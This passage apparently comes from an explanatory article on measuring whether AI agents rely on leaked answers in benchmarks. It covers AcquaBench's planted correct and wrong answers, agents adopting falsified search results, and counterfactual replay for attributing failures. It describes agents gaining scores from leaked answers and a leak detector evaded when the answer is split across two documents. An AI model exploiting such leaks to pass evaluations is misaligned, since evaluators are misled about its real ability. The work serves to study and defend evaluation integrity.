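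The researchers then split the answer across two documents. One question asks about the dedication of a film whose rights Paramount Classics and MTV Films jointly bought. One document said the film is dedicated to "Key-fbbab9ed", and another said this key stands for Sam Phillips. The larger Qwen model combined the two and answered correctly, but the detector scored the run only 0.118 because neither document contained both the question and the answer.

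On 36 questions of this kind, GOLD still beat SHAM by 11.8 points for Llama and 14.6 for the larger Qwen model, while the detector's AUROC fell to 0.376 and 0.142. At 0.142, an honest success received the more suspicious score about 86% of the time. However, Luo and Peng had kept only questions for which no single planted document scored above 0.25 on a similar measure, so the detector was almost bound to fail. The result proves that such leaks are possible but does not show how common they are.

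The two gaps also have different causes. Llama scored 58.3% under CLEAN, 72.2% under GOLD and 60.4% under SHAM, so the correct answer raised its score and the wrong one did not lower it. Qwen scored 79.9%, 84.0% and 69.4% under the same three conditions. Most of its gap came from the wrong answer lowering its score, and its gain of 4.2 points from the correct one could be chance.

### How far the results extend

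All three models date from 2024, but newer ones also follow false sources. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct values in web search results with plausible wrong ones. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted the wrong value about half the time, and 33% to 40% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without searching. In the main experiment, all 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several answered "Albert II" when given altered results.

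A single false document can lower accuracy even more when the true answer takes work to find. *DRNOISE* (2026) describes 100 tasks in which an agent must piece the answer together from business records. Adding one report that directly stated a wrong answer cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 81.7% to 15.7%, although all the true records were still there.

The result also depends on how plausible the wrong answer is. Across the 14 models, Yang and colleagues found that agents adopted plausible wrong values 68.0% of the time but unrelated ones only 12.6% of the time. AcquaBench takes its wrong answers from other questions and matches them only roughly, so a county could replace a screenwriter. More plausible substitutes would probably lower the SHAM scores and widen the gap between GOLD and SHAM, even if the agents needed the correct answer no more than before. This makes the size of the gap hard to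 compare between benchmarks.

The swap is easier when answers are short, and the usable answers averaged about 2.5 words, compared with 8.2 for the rejected ones. Replacing a name takes one edit, but replacing a bug fix would require a wrong fix that looks just as convincing. Scoring can also hide dependence on the suspected source. In another variant, Luo and Peng planted reworded answers, such as "Peachtree St." for "Peachtree Street". An agent that copies the reworded answer gets only one of the two words right and fails, and the larger Qwen model scored 10.5 points lower under GOLD than under CLEAN.

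The planted sentences were also unusually direct, so AcquaBench can't be used to estimate how often agents find and use leaks in real evaluations. That requires an audit of real transcripts. But accidental leaks can have effects of similar size. *CausalGame* (2026), a benchmark in which agents run experiments inside a game, accidentally revealed the name of the hidden scenario in some trials. Survival rates were 9 to 28 points higher in those trials, depending on the model.

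### Why one rescued run proves little

An agent that failed under CLEAN, read the planted document and succeeded under GOLD may not have depended on the leak. In a follow-up test, which used one channel and planted documents matched more closely in style, Llama failed 80 of the 135 questions under CLEAN. It got 35 of those 80 right under GOLD, but it also got 11 right under SHAM, where the planted answer was wrong. Changing the document had apparently led the agent to take different steps. Some of the 35 would probably also have become correct whatever the planted sentence said, and nobody can tell which ones.

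The experiment therefore supports claims about groups of runs rather than single runs. It also takes at least three runs per question, or 1,620 per model in the main test. Luo and Peng switched off random sampling, so they ran each condition once. An agent whose actions vary from run to run would need several runs per condition, which is expensive when each run lasts for hours.

The CLEAN condition by itself shows what an agent can do without leaks, as a sealed coding benchmark does. GOLD and SHAM help show whether a leak explains previously reported scores.

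### Replaying a run with one step changed

Changing a source before the run starts affects everything that follows. Counterfactual replay instead keeps the recorded run up to a chosen step, changes that step and lets the agent continue, to see how the result differs. This is different from replaying a model's training, which repeats the process unchanged to check that it gives the same result.

Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, deleted one document at a time from what a small search agent had read and reran the rest of the run. In one example, the agent had to find the party of Hawaii's sixth governor. An early passage gave the governor's name, Linda Lingle, which the agent needed for its next search, but didn't mention parties. A later passage about her party would have added nothing, because the agent already had that information. Across 23,322 deletions,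 a document's usefulness when read alone was almost uncorrelated with its effect on the run. A log reviewer that looks only for documents containing the answer could therefore pick the wrong document as the source of the result.

The study's estimate that 35.7% of documents mattered despite looking useless is probably too high. Deleting a document made the final answer very slightly better on average, so many of the individual effects may come from changing the list rather than from losing that document's content. The experiment has no equivalent of SHAM to separate the two.

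Canale and Soulis (2026) include such a control in *ReplayRCA*. They took failed runs from a simulated online shop and asked other models to correct one action. Their software restores the shop to its state before that action, applies the correction and lets the original agent continue five times. It also does this with the original action, as a placebo. When they restarted failed runs from a random step with the original action, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time, so a useless correction could look effective without the placebo. In one case, a model proposed a different refund amount, and the agent succeeded in none of five attempts, compared with three of five with the original action.

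Repeating a decision can also make an earlier step look responsible for a later mistake, as *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) explains. Suppose an agent greets a customer, wrongly grants a refund and sends a confirmation. It would make this mistake half the time. If the replay starts at the greeting, the agent also decides about the refund again, so half the replays end well and the greeting appears to be at fault. Shah therefore blames the latest step from which a replay still changes the outcome. Here that is the refund decision, because repeating only the confirmation changes nothing. Shah has validated the method only on artificial examples with known causes.

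### Runs that nobody can repeat

A replay can be misleading if the restored state is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. The restored copies were identical to the saved files, but the continuation differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshot had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and saving that position fixed the error. Five restored copies always agreed with each other, so comparing copies would not have revealed the problem.

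Models that run on a provider's servers may not give repeatable outputs either. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent one such model identical requests with the same random seed, and the replies differed in all four comparisons. An evaluator can then only compare the results of many runs with and without the change, which is impossible if the provider has withdrawn the model.

This test is harder still when the agent takes real actions, because nobody can unsend an email to a customer, and a website may have changed since the agent visited it. Shah excludes tools with real side effects for this reason. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a limited alternative, which changes what the model sees at one decision and samples its next action many times without carrying it out. This could show whether a leaked file changes what the agent does next, but not whether it changes the final result.

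Like sealing, these methods cannot remove answers that the model memorised in training, which in AcquaBench simply raise the CLEAN score.
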